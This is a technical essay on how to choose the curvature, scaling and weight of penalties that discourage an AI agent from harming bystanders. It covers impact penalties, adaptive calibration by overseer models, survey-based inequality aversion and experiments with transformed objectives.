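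If an agent in a corridor harms twice as many people in the same way, it does twice as much damage, so summing the losses is the natural choice. Averages are better suited to comparing populations of different sizes. Horton and colleagues require that the number of residents not influence their measure, because planners want to compare a small town with New York. The method of Alamdari and colleagues averages over bystanders if each has an equally likely value function, so doubling the number of bystanders while keeping the caring coefficient fixed halves the penalty for ruining one person.

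Taking the square root of the sum of squares makes a lone victim's penalty equal to her loss, in ordinary units, but it barely penalizes small harms to other people once one person has lost a lot. If one person has already lost 50, taking 1 from somebody else raises the root only from 50 to 50.01, so the agent can inconvenience everyone else with little added penalty. The sum of squares rises by 1 for that harm, regardless of what others have lost.

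The penalty also depends on what counts as one bystander. Suppose each of four family members loses 4. If the agent squares their losses separately, they add 64 to the penalty. If it treats the household as one bystander with a loss of 16, it adds 256, and if it uses the household's average loss, it adds 16. Cousins weights each group in proportion to its size, so that dividing a group into equally affected subgroups doesn't change the result. Here, the squared average loss is multiplied by four, which again gives 64.

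### Dividing by a baseline, a range or a reference action

The obvious response to incompatible scales is to normalise each person's losses. Every divisor, though, carries a claim about what people have in common.

Dividing each loss by the person's baseline treats equal fractional losses as equal. Ann would lose a fifth of what she has and Ben would lose half, so the agent burdens Ann at every p. Raising ℓ/b to the power p is the same as weighting ℓ^p by b^(−p), so the designer gives strong priority to people with low baselines, though she may have meant only to standardize the units.

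Dividing each person's losses by the range between their best and worst outcomes treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. In the running example, ninety-nine of the bystanders can lose at most 1, under action A, while the last can lose 50, under action B. After the division, the penalty is 99 + (1/50)^p for A and 1 for B. The agent now chooses B and ruins the last bystander at every p, because the division has removed the difference in size that the curvature was meant to respond to. Ranges taken over the available actions also change whenever the agent gets a new option. Fixed bounds avoid that problem. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have everyone report utility between the same minimum and maximum, but they stress that this does not make the reports comparable.

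A reference action works better when everyone's losses are measured in the same units. The designer chooses a mild harm as the reference, such as one bystander losing 2, and divides the total penalty by the penalty for that harm, 2^p. The factor c^p then cancels, and λ becomes the task reward that the agent will give up to avoid one reference harm, whatever the value of p. Action A counts as 50 reference harms at p = 1, 25 at p = 2 and 6.25 at p = 4, while B counts as 25, 625 and 390,625. This procedure does not correct one person's units relative to another's.

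### How attainable utility preservation scales its penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a well-known impact penalty with a built-in normalisation. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return it could expect under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that function, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward is

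R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary functions if it does nothing. Turner and colleagues also allow the penalty of some mild action to be the denominator. They need a denominator because multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change its best policy, so the size of its values is arbitrary.

Suppose there are two auxiliary functions, each worth 10 under inaction, and an action changes them by 1 and 5. The ratio is 6/20 = 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if both functions grow tenfold. If only the second grows tenfold, the ratio rises to 51/110 = 0.46. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward, with γ = 0.996 and an episode that continues, adds 250 to each value and cuts the ratio to 0.01. The scheme therefore corrects for a common unit, but it assumes that zero is meaningful and that the functions are comparable.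 The second assumption did little harm in the experiments, because Turner and colleagues drew all the auxiliary rewards at random from between 0 and 1, and the functions did not represent anyone's welfare. If they were the value functions of bystanders, an unlucky choice of units would favour some people over others without making this apparent. Dividing by everybody's total welfare would also bring back the problem with crowds, since each additional person enlarges the divisor.

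The normalisation does give λ a recognisable range. The test environments are small grids with objects to push and people to avoid. In most of them, the task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. The agent can then no longer pursue any of the auxiliary functions, so the penalty's numerator equals its denominator and the reward after the penalty is 1 − λ. Above λ = 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the goal in these environments, even though they differ and the auxiliary functions are random. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default and suggest that a designer can lower λ until the agent behaves effectively.

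Armstrong and Levinstein considered this procedure in 2015 and thought it not especially safe. A designer might lower the weight a million times while the agent does nothing, then skip the safe zone with the next step and get dangerous behaviour. In the running example, either action earns 200. Under the plain sum, the agent is idle while λ is above 4, and just below 4 it chooses B, which ruins one person, because B has the smaller total loss. Squaring the losses helps here. The agent is then idle while λ is above 2 and chooses A below that. Even if B earned 250, the agent would not switch to it until λ fell below about 0.02, so the designer would have a hundredfold range in which to stop.

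### Adjusting λ from observed harm

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt this penalty to agents built on language models and leave out the divisor. Several overseers, which may be smaller models, score each action that the agent proposes. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default. After each decision, the controller observes a harm h between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty weight:

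new λ = λ + η(h − τ)

Here τ is the target rate of harm and η is the step size. With τ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a harmful decision (h = 1) raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless decisions therefore cancel one harmful one, so λ has no net change when one decision in twenty is harmful, which is the target rate.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T decisions, the average harm equals τ plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. Let λ̄ be the level above which the agent always picks the default, which Overman and Bayati assume to be harmless. From there λ can only fall, so it never climbs past λ̄ + η, and with a starting value λ₀ the average harm is at most

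τ + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

This needs no assumption about how situations arise. A bounded delay in observing harm adds a term that shrinks like 1/T. Random errors in the observations average out at the usual 1/√T rate, but a persistent error can add its full size.

If all the scores shrink to a tenth, the controller ends up at a λ ten times as high, so the common unit no longer has to be right, though it still affects how long calibration takes. With η = 0.1, λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 1, the bound after 100 decisions exceeds the target by 0.11. With λ̄ = 10, the excess is 1.01, so the bound guarantees nothing for a harm that cannot exceed 1. Curvature would lengthen calibration further. If an action gains 1 unit of utility and causes a bystander a loss of 0.1, a power penalty deters the agent only once λ reaches 10 at p = 1, 100 at p = 2 and 10,000 at p = 4.

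Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which human annotators have marked ethical violations. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps, violation rates were 6.2, 10.9 and 12.7 per cent for targets of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent without oversight. λ peaked at 0.82 under the strictest target and 0.49 under the loosest.

The controller limits the average rate of violations, regardless of who bears the harm. Five violations in a hundred steps meet a 5 per cent target even if all five hit the same bystander. The controller also does not compare losses between people. The five overseers in the games score different ethical concerns from 0 to 10, and the penalty treats a point from one as equal to a point from another. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. This is a serious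 gap for bystanders, since rare, heavy losses are the main reason for curving the penalty. A designer could use the controller to set λ for a convex penalty, but would still have to put individual losses on a common scale beforehand.

### Noise in the estimates

The errors in recorded losses considered so far have been systematic. Random errors that average to zero still raise the cost on average, because a convex cost rises more for an overestimate than it falls for an equal underestimate. A 10 per cent overestimate raises a person's cost by 21 per cent at p = 2, 46 per cent at p = 4 and 159 per cent at p = 10.

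Suppose an action harms none of the hundred bystanders, but the agent's estimates of their welfare have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. Since gains count as zero, only errors that look like losses enter the penalty. On average, the plain sum of these apparent losses is about 200 and the sum of their squares is 1,250, which is half the penalty for ruining someone. If the baseline is inaction, doing nothing has a loss of zero by definition, so the noise biases the agent towards doing nothing, and the bias grows with p.

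As p grows, the penalty depends increasingly on the estimate with the largest error. The largest of a hundred such errors is about 12.5 on average, and the largest of ten thousand is about 19, so under minimax loss a harmless action gets a higher penalty when more people are present. The errors can also lead the agent to cause real harm. If it misreads one of the hundred small losses under action A as 50, the sum of squares for A becomes 99 + 2,500 = 2,599. The agent then chooses the alternative, which ruins one person but has a penalty of only 2,500, to avoid an injury that nobody would have suffered.

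Repeated measurement helps if the agent averages the measurements before applying φ. With 25 independent measurements of each person, the standard deviation of the average is 1, and the spurious sum of squares drops from 1,250 to 50. If the agent squares each measurement and then averages, the sum stays at 1,250. An ex post penalty, which transforms the losses that actually occur, should still count variation in a bystander's loss that comes from a real risk to her. It should not count variation in the measurements that comes from a poor sensor, since this doesn't affect her, so the agent needs some way to tell the two apart.

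### Exaggerated complaints

When bystanders estimate their own losses, curvature changes how much they gain by overstating them. Someone who loses 10 and reports 20 adds 10 to the plain sum, 300 to the sum of squares and 150,000 to the sum of fourth powers. Under minimax loss, the largest reported loss alone determines the choice. Overstatement most hurts people whose losses really are heavy, because the convex cost can no longer single them out as intended.

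Under alpha-fairness, people can raise the penalty for their own losses by understating their welfare. At α = 1, Ann gains nothing by multiplying her whole welfare scale, but she can gain by claiming to have 25 instead of 100. A loss of 20 would then appear to leave her with 5, and her penalty would rise from 0.22 to 1.61, above Ben's 0.69.

A ceiling on reports limits how far anybody can exaggerate. It also compresses the honest reports of people near the ceiling, and if everyone reports the maximum, the agent cannot tell large losses from small ones and can only count the people reporting them.

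### How much data a power mean needs

The outlook is better for the power mean than these examples suggest. Cousins derives a bound for losses between 0 and r, with m independent observations for each of g groups, or here g bystanders. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated power mean is within

r · √(ln(2g/δ)/(2m))

of the true one. The argument has two steps. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, limits the error in every person's average loss at once, and for p of at least 1 the power mean cannot be off by more than the largest of those errors. The exponent p does not appear in the bound. With r = 60, a hundred bystanders and δ = 0.05, a hundred observations of each person give an error of at most 12.2, and ten thousand give 1.2. A second bound uses the variance of the losses. If no variance exceeds 25, a hundred observations are enough for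 an error of 3.7.

The additive form has no comparable guarantee across the family. Cousins points out that its scale and even its units vary with p, so a fixed error tolerance means different things at different values of p. He prefers the power mean partly for this reason, and both forms rank options identically. The choice is harder for a designer of side-effect penalties because the sum, unlike the power mean, keeps its protection as the number of people grows.

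Nash welfare is difficult to estimate in either form. In the example from Cousins with two groups, one of which is almost always at zero, estimating the geometric mean to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 7,500 observations, whereas an ordinary average close to zero would need a few hundred. Giving the poor group less weight increases the number needed, because the weighted geometric mean then rises even more steeply from zero. A weight of a quarter requires roughly 19 million observations, and a weight of a tenth requires about 3 × 10¹⁷.

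These bounds assume that the agent has data on everybody, but Berdoz and Wattenhofer question only a sample of the population about simulated futures. If the agent asks ten of the hundred bystanders about action B, it misses the victim nine times out of ten and records no loss for the curvature to magnify. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee of near-optimal policies covers every finite exponent, though not pure maximin, and requires a very accurate model of the world. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the truth, which is zero when the two match. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of a tenth of the possible range of discounted welfare, this divergence must stay below about 0.0000001 for every state and action.

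A high p can also worsen overfitting in training, even when a bound doesn't depend on p. Cousins trained classifiers to predict from census data whether people earn more than 50,000 dollars a year, minimising the power mean of the errors in five racial groups for values of p from 1 to 32. He first divided each group's error by the group's share of high earners, because that share differs so much between groups. At p = 1 the small groups fared badly, as expected when 85 per cent of the people are white. As p rose, the errors fell first for Black people, who made up 9.6 per cent, and at larger p for Native Americans, who made up less than 1 per cent. But the gap between training error and test error also widened, particularly in the smallest groups, because a high p gave most of the influence to about 400 people and the classifier fitted their peculiarities.

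## Choosing the curvature

The designer has to choose p, and the choice can change what the agent does. In the running example, the agent ruins one bystander at p = 1.1 but takes one unit from everybody at p = 1.5. Sundar and colleagues report that there is no straightforward way to find the right p for an application, and that the right α is often just as hard to see in advance. A designer can start from people's judgements about particular trade-offs, from axioms, or from the results each value produces. She can also try to avoid settling on a single value.

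### Exchange-rate questions

The economist Arthur Okun proposed a thought experiment in 1975. Money can travel from the rich to the poor only in a leaky bucket, and the question is how much leakage one would accept before giving up the transfer. Under alpha-fairness, the answer determines α. Suppose one person has 80 and another has 20, and the designer would take a unit from the richer one as long as at least 0.4 of it arrives. At that breaking point 0.4 × 20^(−α) = 80^(−α), so 4^α = 2.5 and

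α = ln 2.5 / ln 4 ≈ 0.66.

For side effects, asking about losses is more natural. Suppose the agent must impose a loss on either Ann, who has 100, or Ben, who has 10 and would lose 5. The designer decides how large Ann's loss could be before burdening Ben would be better. If the answer is 30, solving g(100) − g(70) = g(10) − g(5) gives α ≈ 0.73. The exchange rate for very small changes would give α = ln 6 / ln 10 ≈ 0.78, which is slightly too high for losses this large.

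For a convex cost, the designer can ask what loss to each of the hundred bystanders would be as bad as one person's losing 50. If the answer is 2, then 100 × 2^p = 50^p, and

p = ln 100 / ln 25 ≈ 1.43.

One answer fixes the parameter only if the person's judgements fit the family. If they do, someone who answers 2 here will also answer 1 when the single victim loses 25, and 0.2 when she loses 5. A second question therefore tests whether the family fits as well as whether the parameter value is right.

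### What people say about health

In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* (2016), the health economists Robson, Asaria and colleagues put questions of this kind to the public in an online survey. They told respondents that the poorest fifth of people can expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Respondents then chose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always added 3 years for the poorest fifth and 7 for the richest. Programme B always added 3 years for the richest fifth, while its gain for the poorest fell from 8 years in the first choice to 2 in the last. The point at which a respondent switched from B to A gives her α, because the two programmes must have the same equally distributed equivalent there.

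Among the 244 people with usable answers, the median α was 10.95. At the starting levels, this gives a small gain to the poorest fifth about 7 times the weight of the same gain to the richest fifth ((74/62)^10.95 ≈ 7). Robson and colleagues also fitted the exponential family and found a median κ of 0.15 per year of health, which implies a ratio of about 6.

These figures are less precise than they look. An α of 10.95 corresponds to switching when B gives the poorest 3.5 years, the midpoint between two of the choices on offer. By the same equation, a person indifferent at 4 years has an α of about 7.4, and one indifferent at 3 years has an infinite α, since she gives up four years for the richest and gains nothing for the poorest. The median respondent's α could therefore lie anywhere above about 7.4. The reported 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 10.95 to 10.95 only because resampling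 the answers never moved the median into another category.

*Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) repeated the exercise with starting levels of 58 and 72 years and found a median α of 9.1. The median American switched at the same point as the median English respondent, so the lower α comes from the different starting levels and isn't evidence that attitudes differ. Of the 965 respondents, only 440 gave answers that fitted one of the predefined patterns. Of these, 132 always chose A and 154 always chose B, even in the last choice, where B is worse for both rich and poor. Only 35 people gave the median answer.

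An agent with α = 9.1 would therefore act on a view that few respondents hold. No value of α would satisfy the people who always chose B, because every alpha-fair function prefers an outcome that is better for everyone. Robson and colleagues classed 27 per cent of their own respondents as egalitarians of this sort.

Other British studies disagree widely. The review *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health* found 15 studies, of which eight reported aversion to inequality, two reported none and five had mixed results. In the studies that allow an estimate of α above zero, it ranges from 5.76 to 28.9. With α at 28.9, a respondent in the survey by Robson and colleagues would take four healthy years from the richest fifth to give the poorest fifth about six extra days.

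Robson and colleagues suggest several reasons why that estimate, from Dolan and Tsuchiya, is so much higher than theirs. Dolan and Tsuchiya interviewed people face to face, which may have encouraged them to give respectable answers. They also offered choices in half-year steps, which let respondents express more extreme aversion, and they did not show the animated video that Robson and colleagues used to slow people's thinking. The lowest estimates come from a study that described the groups neutrally, without calling them rich and poor.

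### Figures for income, and losses caused by an AI

Estimates of α for income depend even more on the method. According to *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?*, leaky-bucket experiments give values close to zero. Larger samples give significantly higher values when people choose between income distributions directly, for instance on behalf of an imaginary grandchild. Respondents who don't know where in society the grandchild will end up may choose the more equal society out of caution, so their answers reflect dislike of risk as well as dislike of inequality.

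Governments use moderate values. The British Treasury's 2022 Green Book suggests 1.3 for weighting money by the recipient's income, which makes a pound worth about 2.5 times as much to a household with half the typical income. The US Office of Management and Budget recommended 1.4 in its 2023 guidance on regulation, which the Trump administration revoked in 2025.

The health figures are high because healthy life expectancy varies so little. When the levels are 62 and 74 years, α has to be about 11 for a gain to the poorest to count seven times as much as a gain to the richest. An α of 1.2 is enough if one group has five times the income of another. The high figures therefore don't show that people care far more about equality in health than in income, and the same COVID-19 study cites surveys that suggest the opposite. Applied to bystanders with 80 and 20, the English median would weight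 the poorer one's losses nearly four million times as heavily.

A designer therefore cannot copy a value of α from one scale to another. She can at most copy the weights, and only if the people and the stakes are similar. The income values are closest to usable when an agent costs people money and the designer knows what they earn. But these values mostly reflect how much less an extra pound adds to a rich person's welfare, so a designer who has already converted losses into welfare would count that effect twice if she then set α to 1.3.

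Both programmes in the health surveys improve everyone's health, whereas a side-effect penalty concerns people whom the agent makes worse off. Respondents may judge imposed losses more severely than unequal gains. The analysis of the surveys also explains every answer by the health levels people end up with, so it provides no estimate of p, which concerns the size of a loss.

Survey figures can still settle a decision that needs only a rough value of α. Robson and colleagues apply theirs to reminders for bowel cancer screening in England. Sending reminders to everyone gains 4,000 healthy years per 100,000 people, while targeting the poorest areas gains 3,850 but narrows the health gap. The targeted programme is better if α exceeds 8, so a health service that trusts the survey needs to know only whether it does, though the survey's coarse answers leave some doubt even about that.

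### The case for α = 1

Nash's bargaining theory is the best-known argument for a particular curvature. Nash set conditions for a reasonable agreement between two people and proved that only maximising the product of their gains satisfies them all. No other available agreement may make one person better off without making the other worse off. The agreement must treat the two people alike if their positions are alike, and it must not change when unchosen options are removed. It must not depend on the units or zero point of either person's utility.

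The last condition largely determines the result. Suppose two people can divide a resource so that the first gets a utility of up to 40, the second gets up to 160, and any mixture is possible. If we divide the first person's utility by 20 and the second's by 80, each can get up to 2, so their positions are alike and both should get 1. In the original units, the first person gets 20 and the second gets 80. Maximizing an alpha-fair function with α = 2 would instead give them about 27 and 53, and maximin would give them 32 each.

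Chen and Hooker object that a condition this strong arguably rules out the comparisons needed to judge fairness. In the example, 20 and 80 count as equal shares in the proof because, under its condition, no one can say that 80 is more. If a designer can compare the bystanders' units and sees that one person has four times as much as the other, the proof is no reason to ignore the difference.

Harsanyi, Rubinstein and others gave a different argument by describing rational procedures, such as alternating offers, that lead to Nash's solution or close to it. (Harsanyi also gave the best-known argument for the plain sum, which uses a different value of α.) This argument also has the problem of unfair default points, and it has little force for bystanders. They usually have nothing to withhold from the agent, as when a robot blocks a corridor without needing the consent of the people it delays.

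The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Chen and Hooker also discuss, is based on other axioms and is not an alpha-fair rule. It gives everyone the same fraction of the greatest gain available to them. A designer can use axioms to see what choosing α = 1 commits her to, but she still has to decide whether to accept those axioms.

### Raising the curvature until the result is tolerable

According to Sundar and colleagues, engineers usually choose the curvature by solving the problem for several values of α or p, computing a fairness index for each solution, and checking whether the trade-off looks satisfactory.

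Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, turn this into a rule. They recommend that the user set the largest tolerable gap between the best-served and worst-served communities, then take the smallest α that keeps the gap within that limit. They wanted to select residents of Sitka, an Alaskan town with frequent landslides, who would learn how to stay safe and pass the advice on. From interviews and voter lists they built simulated social networks of 5,940 people in 16 communities, defined by age, politics and how settled people were in the town. A community's utility is the share of its members whom the advice reaches, and the program maximises an alpha-fair function of these shares (their parameter equals 1 − α).

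In Sitka, different values of α produced gaps between 4 and 26 per cent. The smallest gap came with a 36 per cent fall in the number of people reached, and the largest with a 5 per cent fall. An α of 10 produced a gap close to that of a maximin rule. As the town trained more people, narrowing the gap led to a smaller fall in the number reached.

A user can look for the right α by bisection, testing the middle of a range and keeping the half that contains the answer. This works if the gap shrinks steadily as α rises, which is not guaranteed. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that when communities are connected, any welfare function satisfying their other principles will sometimes prefer an outcome with a wider gap over one with a narrower gap that reaches at least as many people in total. They did not see this in the networks they tested.

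The same thing can happen with convex costs. Suppose an agent can make two people lose 9 each, or make one person lose 10 and ten others lose 0.9 each. At p = 1 the total costs are 18 and 19, so the agent chooses the first option. At p = 2 they are 162 and 108, so it chooses the second, and the largest loss rises from 9 to 10. Above p = 6.6 it switches back to the first. A designer who wants nobody to lose more than 9.5 would therefore find p = 1 and p = 7 acceptable but not p = 2. It is safer to try a range of values of p and check every result.

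Sundar and colleagues avoid the search by imposing a minimum level of fairness. Their parameter ε runs from 0 to 1 and determines the lowest allowed value of Jain's index. Raising ε never raises the best achievable total, so bisection is reliable. But the index is a poor guide to side effects. In the running example, the index for remaining welfare is 0.993 under action B, barely below the value of 1 for a perfectly equal outcome. The index for losses is 0.01 whenever exactly one bystander is harmed, whether she loses 50 units or a hundredth of a unit.

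Some designers may prefer to treat groups equally by choosing the α at which two groups have the same selection rate. In the model of Chen and colleagues, which selects people for loans or interviews, such an α may not exist. In their scenario where selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group, if the lender must select 80 per cent of all applicants, equal rates would mean selecting people whom the loan would hurt while better candidates remained in the other group, and no value of α leads to that choice.

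### The price of fairness

Rahmattalabi and colleagues measure what fairness costs by the *price of fairness*, the share of the highest achievable total that a fair rule gives up:

price = 1 − (total under the fair rule)/(highest total).

In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis proved limits on how much of the highest achievable total can be lost by choosing the fair outcome instead. They assumed that any mixture of achievable outcomes is also achievable, and that each of n people could get the same maximum if the others were ignored. The share lost is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n at α = 1, and at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under maximin. These limits are 8.6 and 11.1 per cent for two people, and 81 and 96 per cent for a hundred. In a 2012 paper they extended the analysis to every α, and found that the share of the total that remains in the worst case shrinks like n^(−α/(1+α)).

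A slightly weaker limit for α = 1 has a short proof. Set everyone's maximum to 1, and let F be the total under the fair rule and S the highest total. The fair outcome u* maximises the sum of logarithms, which implies that the ratios uᵢ/u*ᵢ add up to at most n for every achievable outcome u. In the outcome that gives person i her maximum, the ratio 1/u*ᵢ is therefore at most n, so u*ᵢ is at least 1/n and F is at least 1. For the outcome with the highest total, the same bound and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality give S² ≤ nF. F/S is therefore at least 1/S and at least S/n, and the larger of these is never below 1/√n. The price of fairness, 1 − F/S, is thus at most 1 − 1/√n, or 90 per cent for a hundred people.

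These limits concern shares of total welfare, which can make the cost look very small or very large. In the running example, choosing A over B costs 0.84 per cent of total welfare but doubles the total loss. For a side-effect penalty the total loss is the more informative figure, and it has a limit of its own. If the agent minimises the sum of p-th powers over n bystanders, the total loss it causes is at most

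n^(1−1/p)

times the smallest total available. The reason is that the chosen option has a sum of powers no higher than that of the option with the smallest total, T, and that sum is at most T^p. For a given sum of powers, the total is greatest when everyone loses the same amount, which gives the factor.

With a hundred bystanders, the factor is 4.6 at p = 1.5, 10 at p = 2 and close to 100 for very large p. At p = 2, the agent comes near the limit when it takes just under 5 from each of a hundred people to save one of them from losing 50. A designer who will accept at most five times the smallest total loss needs a p no higher than about 1.54. But the limit grows with the number of bystanders, and with 10,000 of them the same p allows a factor of 25.

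### Learning the curvature from judgements

A designer who finds abstract questions hard to answer may still be able to say which of two outcomes is worse. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how a program can infer a decision-maker's welfare function from such comparisons or from numerical ratings of outcomes. The paper assumes the function is a power mean of people's utilities with an exponent of 1 − α, possibly with a separate weight for each person.

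If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. The preferred outcome in any pair can change only a limited number of times as α varies, so a set of comparisons divides the range of α into a limited number of intervals. Every value of α within an interval gives the same answers. If the weights are unknown, the number of comparisons needed grows slightly faster than the number of people.

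The guarantees are very conservative. For a hundred people with known weights, the formula requires about six million error-free comparisons to be 95 per cent sure that the learned rule's error rate is within ten percentage points of the best possible. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method only on simulated comparisons, not on human moral judgements. They took estimated utilities for 18 people involved with an American food charity, chose a welfare function, and used it to generate noisy comparisons. With enough data, the program predicted new comparisons well. But when the true α was 2.62, the estimates of α varied a good deal, apparently because changing α near that value barely affects how well the function fits.

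That matters little if the agent will face choices like those in the data, but values of α that fit the data equally well can lead to different choices when the crowd is larger or a loss is heavier. The method also assumes that the utilities are accurate, and it reproduces the decision-maker's choices, including her mistakes. If an official never noticed that one neighbourhood bore every burden, the method would treat her as having given that neighbourhood a low weight.

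### A few policies for every curvature

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, leave the choice of α open. Their program computes a small *portfolio* of policies such that, for every α from 0 to infinity, at least one policy achieves a required fraction ρ of the best possible equally distributed equivalent. A person can then compare these policies instead of picking a value of α.

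The program starts near maximin. With n people, the equally distributed equivalent at a given α above 1 is at most n^(1/(α−1)) times the lowest welfare. With a hundred people and ρ = 0.9, this factor falls to 1/0.9 at an α of about 45, so the best policy at that α also reaches at least 90 per cent of the optimum at every higher α. The program then lowers α until the policy is no longer guaranteed to reach that level, computes a new best policy at that point, and continues down to the plain sum. The number of policies required grows with ln(U/L)/ln(1/ρ), where U and L are the highest and lowest rewards anyone can receive in a step, but not with the number of people.

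Kim and colleagues tried this on a simulated taxi with four routes, on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on phone calls from health workers to mothers in India. No portfolio needed more than ten policies. In the disaster problem, one policy guaranteed 71 per cent of the optimum at every α, two guaranteed 90 per cent and four guaranteed 99.8 per cent. In the health problem, one policy achieved 92 per cent. These percentages are relative to the best of a fixed set of policies trained beforehand, so they could be lower if a better policy exists outside the set. Finding the five-policy portfolio for the disaster problem took 62 searches for a best policy. A quicker method took five searches and reached 92 per cent.

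In the running example, action A is a portfolio by itself. It is the best choice for α above 0.93, and at lower values it still achieves at least 99.2 per cent of the optimum. Action B achieves only 17 per cent of the optimum under maximin. The power mean of losses under A is at most twice that under B for any p, while under B it can be fifty times that under A. A designer can therefore choose A without settling on α or p.

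She will not always be so lucky, and an agent that acts alone has to pick one policy from the portfolio. It could pick the one with the best worst-case percentage, but extreme values of α would have great influence, since a single bad result under maximin can rule out a policy. Limiting α to values that somebody defends would reduce this influence.

### Averaging over moral uncertainty

A designer who is unsure which value of p to use could instead assign each value a probability and minimise the average penalty. The result depends on how she scales the penalties for different values of p relative to one another. Suppose she considers only p = 1 and p = 4, and each penalty is the sum of the losses raised to the power p. Action A has a penalty of 100 either way, while B has a penalty of 50 at p = 1 and 6.25 million at p = 4. The agent chooses A whenever the probability of p = 4 exceeds eight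 in a million, so its choice can depend on a value of p that the designer thinks is almost certainly wrong.

With power means, A scores 1 under either view, while B scores 0.5 under p = 1 and 15.8 under p = 4, so the agent chooses A only if the probability of p = 4 exceeds 3.3 per cent. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), defend rescaling each moral view so that its verdicts have the same variance across the options. With only two options, this makes the difference between A and B the same size under both views, and the agent chooses A only if p = 4 is more likely than p = 1. The power mean seems a sensible compromise, because it keeps every view in ordinary units of loss and still reflects that much more is at stake under p = 4.

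### A worked procedure

Suppose a unit of welfare in the running example is an hour of free time, so that action A takes one hour from everyone and action B takes 50 from one person. The designer fixes this unit before questioning respondents, so that they judge hours rather than abstract points. The p estimated from their answers will then reflect both how much harder each further hour is to lose and any extra moral weight they give to large losses.

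She asks several people, including some who use the building where the agent will work, how many people losing one hour each would be as bad as one person losing ten. Suppose the median answer is 30. She also asks how many people losing ten hours each would be as bad as one person losing 50, and the median answer is 12. Under a power cost,

p = ln 30 / ln 10 ≈ 1.48 and p = ln 12 / ln 5 ≈ 1.54.

The two answers imply nearly the same p, and p = 1.5 reproduces them closely, giving 31.6 and 11.2 people. An exponential cost fits much worse. Matching the answer of 30 people requires a κ of about 0.21, which implies that around 4,400 people losing ten hours each would be as bad as one losing 50, while the respondents' answer was 12. If the two values of p had been far apart, she would have needed a different cost function, or respondents who understood the questions better. She should also look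 at the individual answers, since a median of 30 could come from one group that says 10 and another that says a million.

Choosing the penalty weight λ requires asking separately how much task reward the agent should give up to spare one person the loss of one hour. If the answer is 1 and the task earns 200, action A is worth 100 and action B is worth −154, so the agent chooses A. If only B is available, it does nothing.

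She then tests p = 1.5 on choices she did not use to set it. She asks the respondents for their own verdicts before showing them the agent's.

| The agent can burden | or burden | Penalties | It burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 1 hour each | one person, 50 hours | 100 and 354 | the hundred |
| 1,000 people, 1 hour each | one person, 50 hours | 1,000 and 354 | the one |
| 10,000 people, 6 minutes each | one person, 50 hours | 316 and 354 | the ten thousand |
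| two people, 40 hours each | one person, 50 hours | 506 and 354 | the one |

If respondents would rather have a thousand people lose an hour each than one person lose 50 hours, p has to be at least 1.77. At p = 1.77, about 59 people losing an hour each would count the same as one person losing ten hours, but respondents had earlier put that number at 30. No single p fits both judgements, so the designer has to show respondents the conflict or add a separate rule, such as a cap on individual losses.

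A raised baseline remains a problem. At p = 1.5, adding ten hours to every loss makes the agent switch back to action B. Raising p to 1.6 makes it choose A again, but only narrowly, and increases the number of one-hour losses that equal one ten-hour loss from 31.6 to 40. The designer does better to leave p at 1.5 and find out whether the agent really causes everyone to lose those ten hours.

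## Experiments with transformed objectives

A designer who has chosen a curvature still has to test whether an agent trained with it behaves as the formulas predict. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) ran the experiments closest to a side-effect penalty in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*. They trained agents in small grid worlds on two scores, one for the task and one for safety, and transformed each score before adding them. They note that the scores could instead represent different people, and balancing them would then be a form of fairness between those people.

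### Five transforms

Let x be a score that is negative when the agent has done damage or fallen short. Smith and colleagues proposed four transforms and compared them with an older one, MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), which Rolf introduced in 2020.

| Transform | x above zero | x at or below zero |
|---|---|---|
| MORE | −e^(−x) | −e^(−x) |
| ELA (exponential loss aversion) | 1 − e^(−x) | 1 − e^(−x) |
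| SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) | ln(x + 1) | 1 − e^(−x) |
| LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) | x + 1 − e^(−x) | x + 1 − e^(−x) |
| SEBA (squared error based alignment), task score | x | x |
| SEBA, safety score | not allowed | −x² |

For a shortfall ℓ = −x, both ELA and SFELLA subtract e^ℓ − 1, which is the exponential cost with κ = 1. They differ only for gains, where ELA adds at most 1 while SFELLA's logarithm keeps rising. MORE is ELA minus a constant, and Smith and colleagues found that the two produced identical behaviour. SEBA squares the safety shortfall and leaves the task score unchanged, so it has the same form as a side-effect penalty with p = 2.

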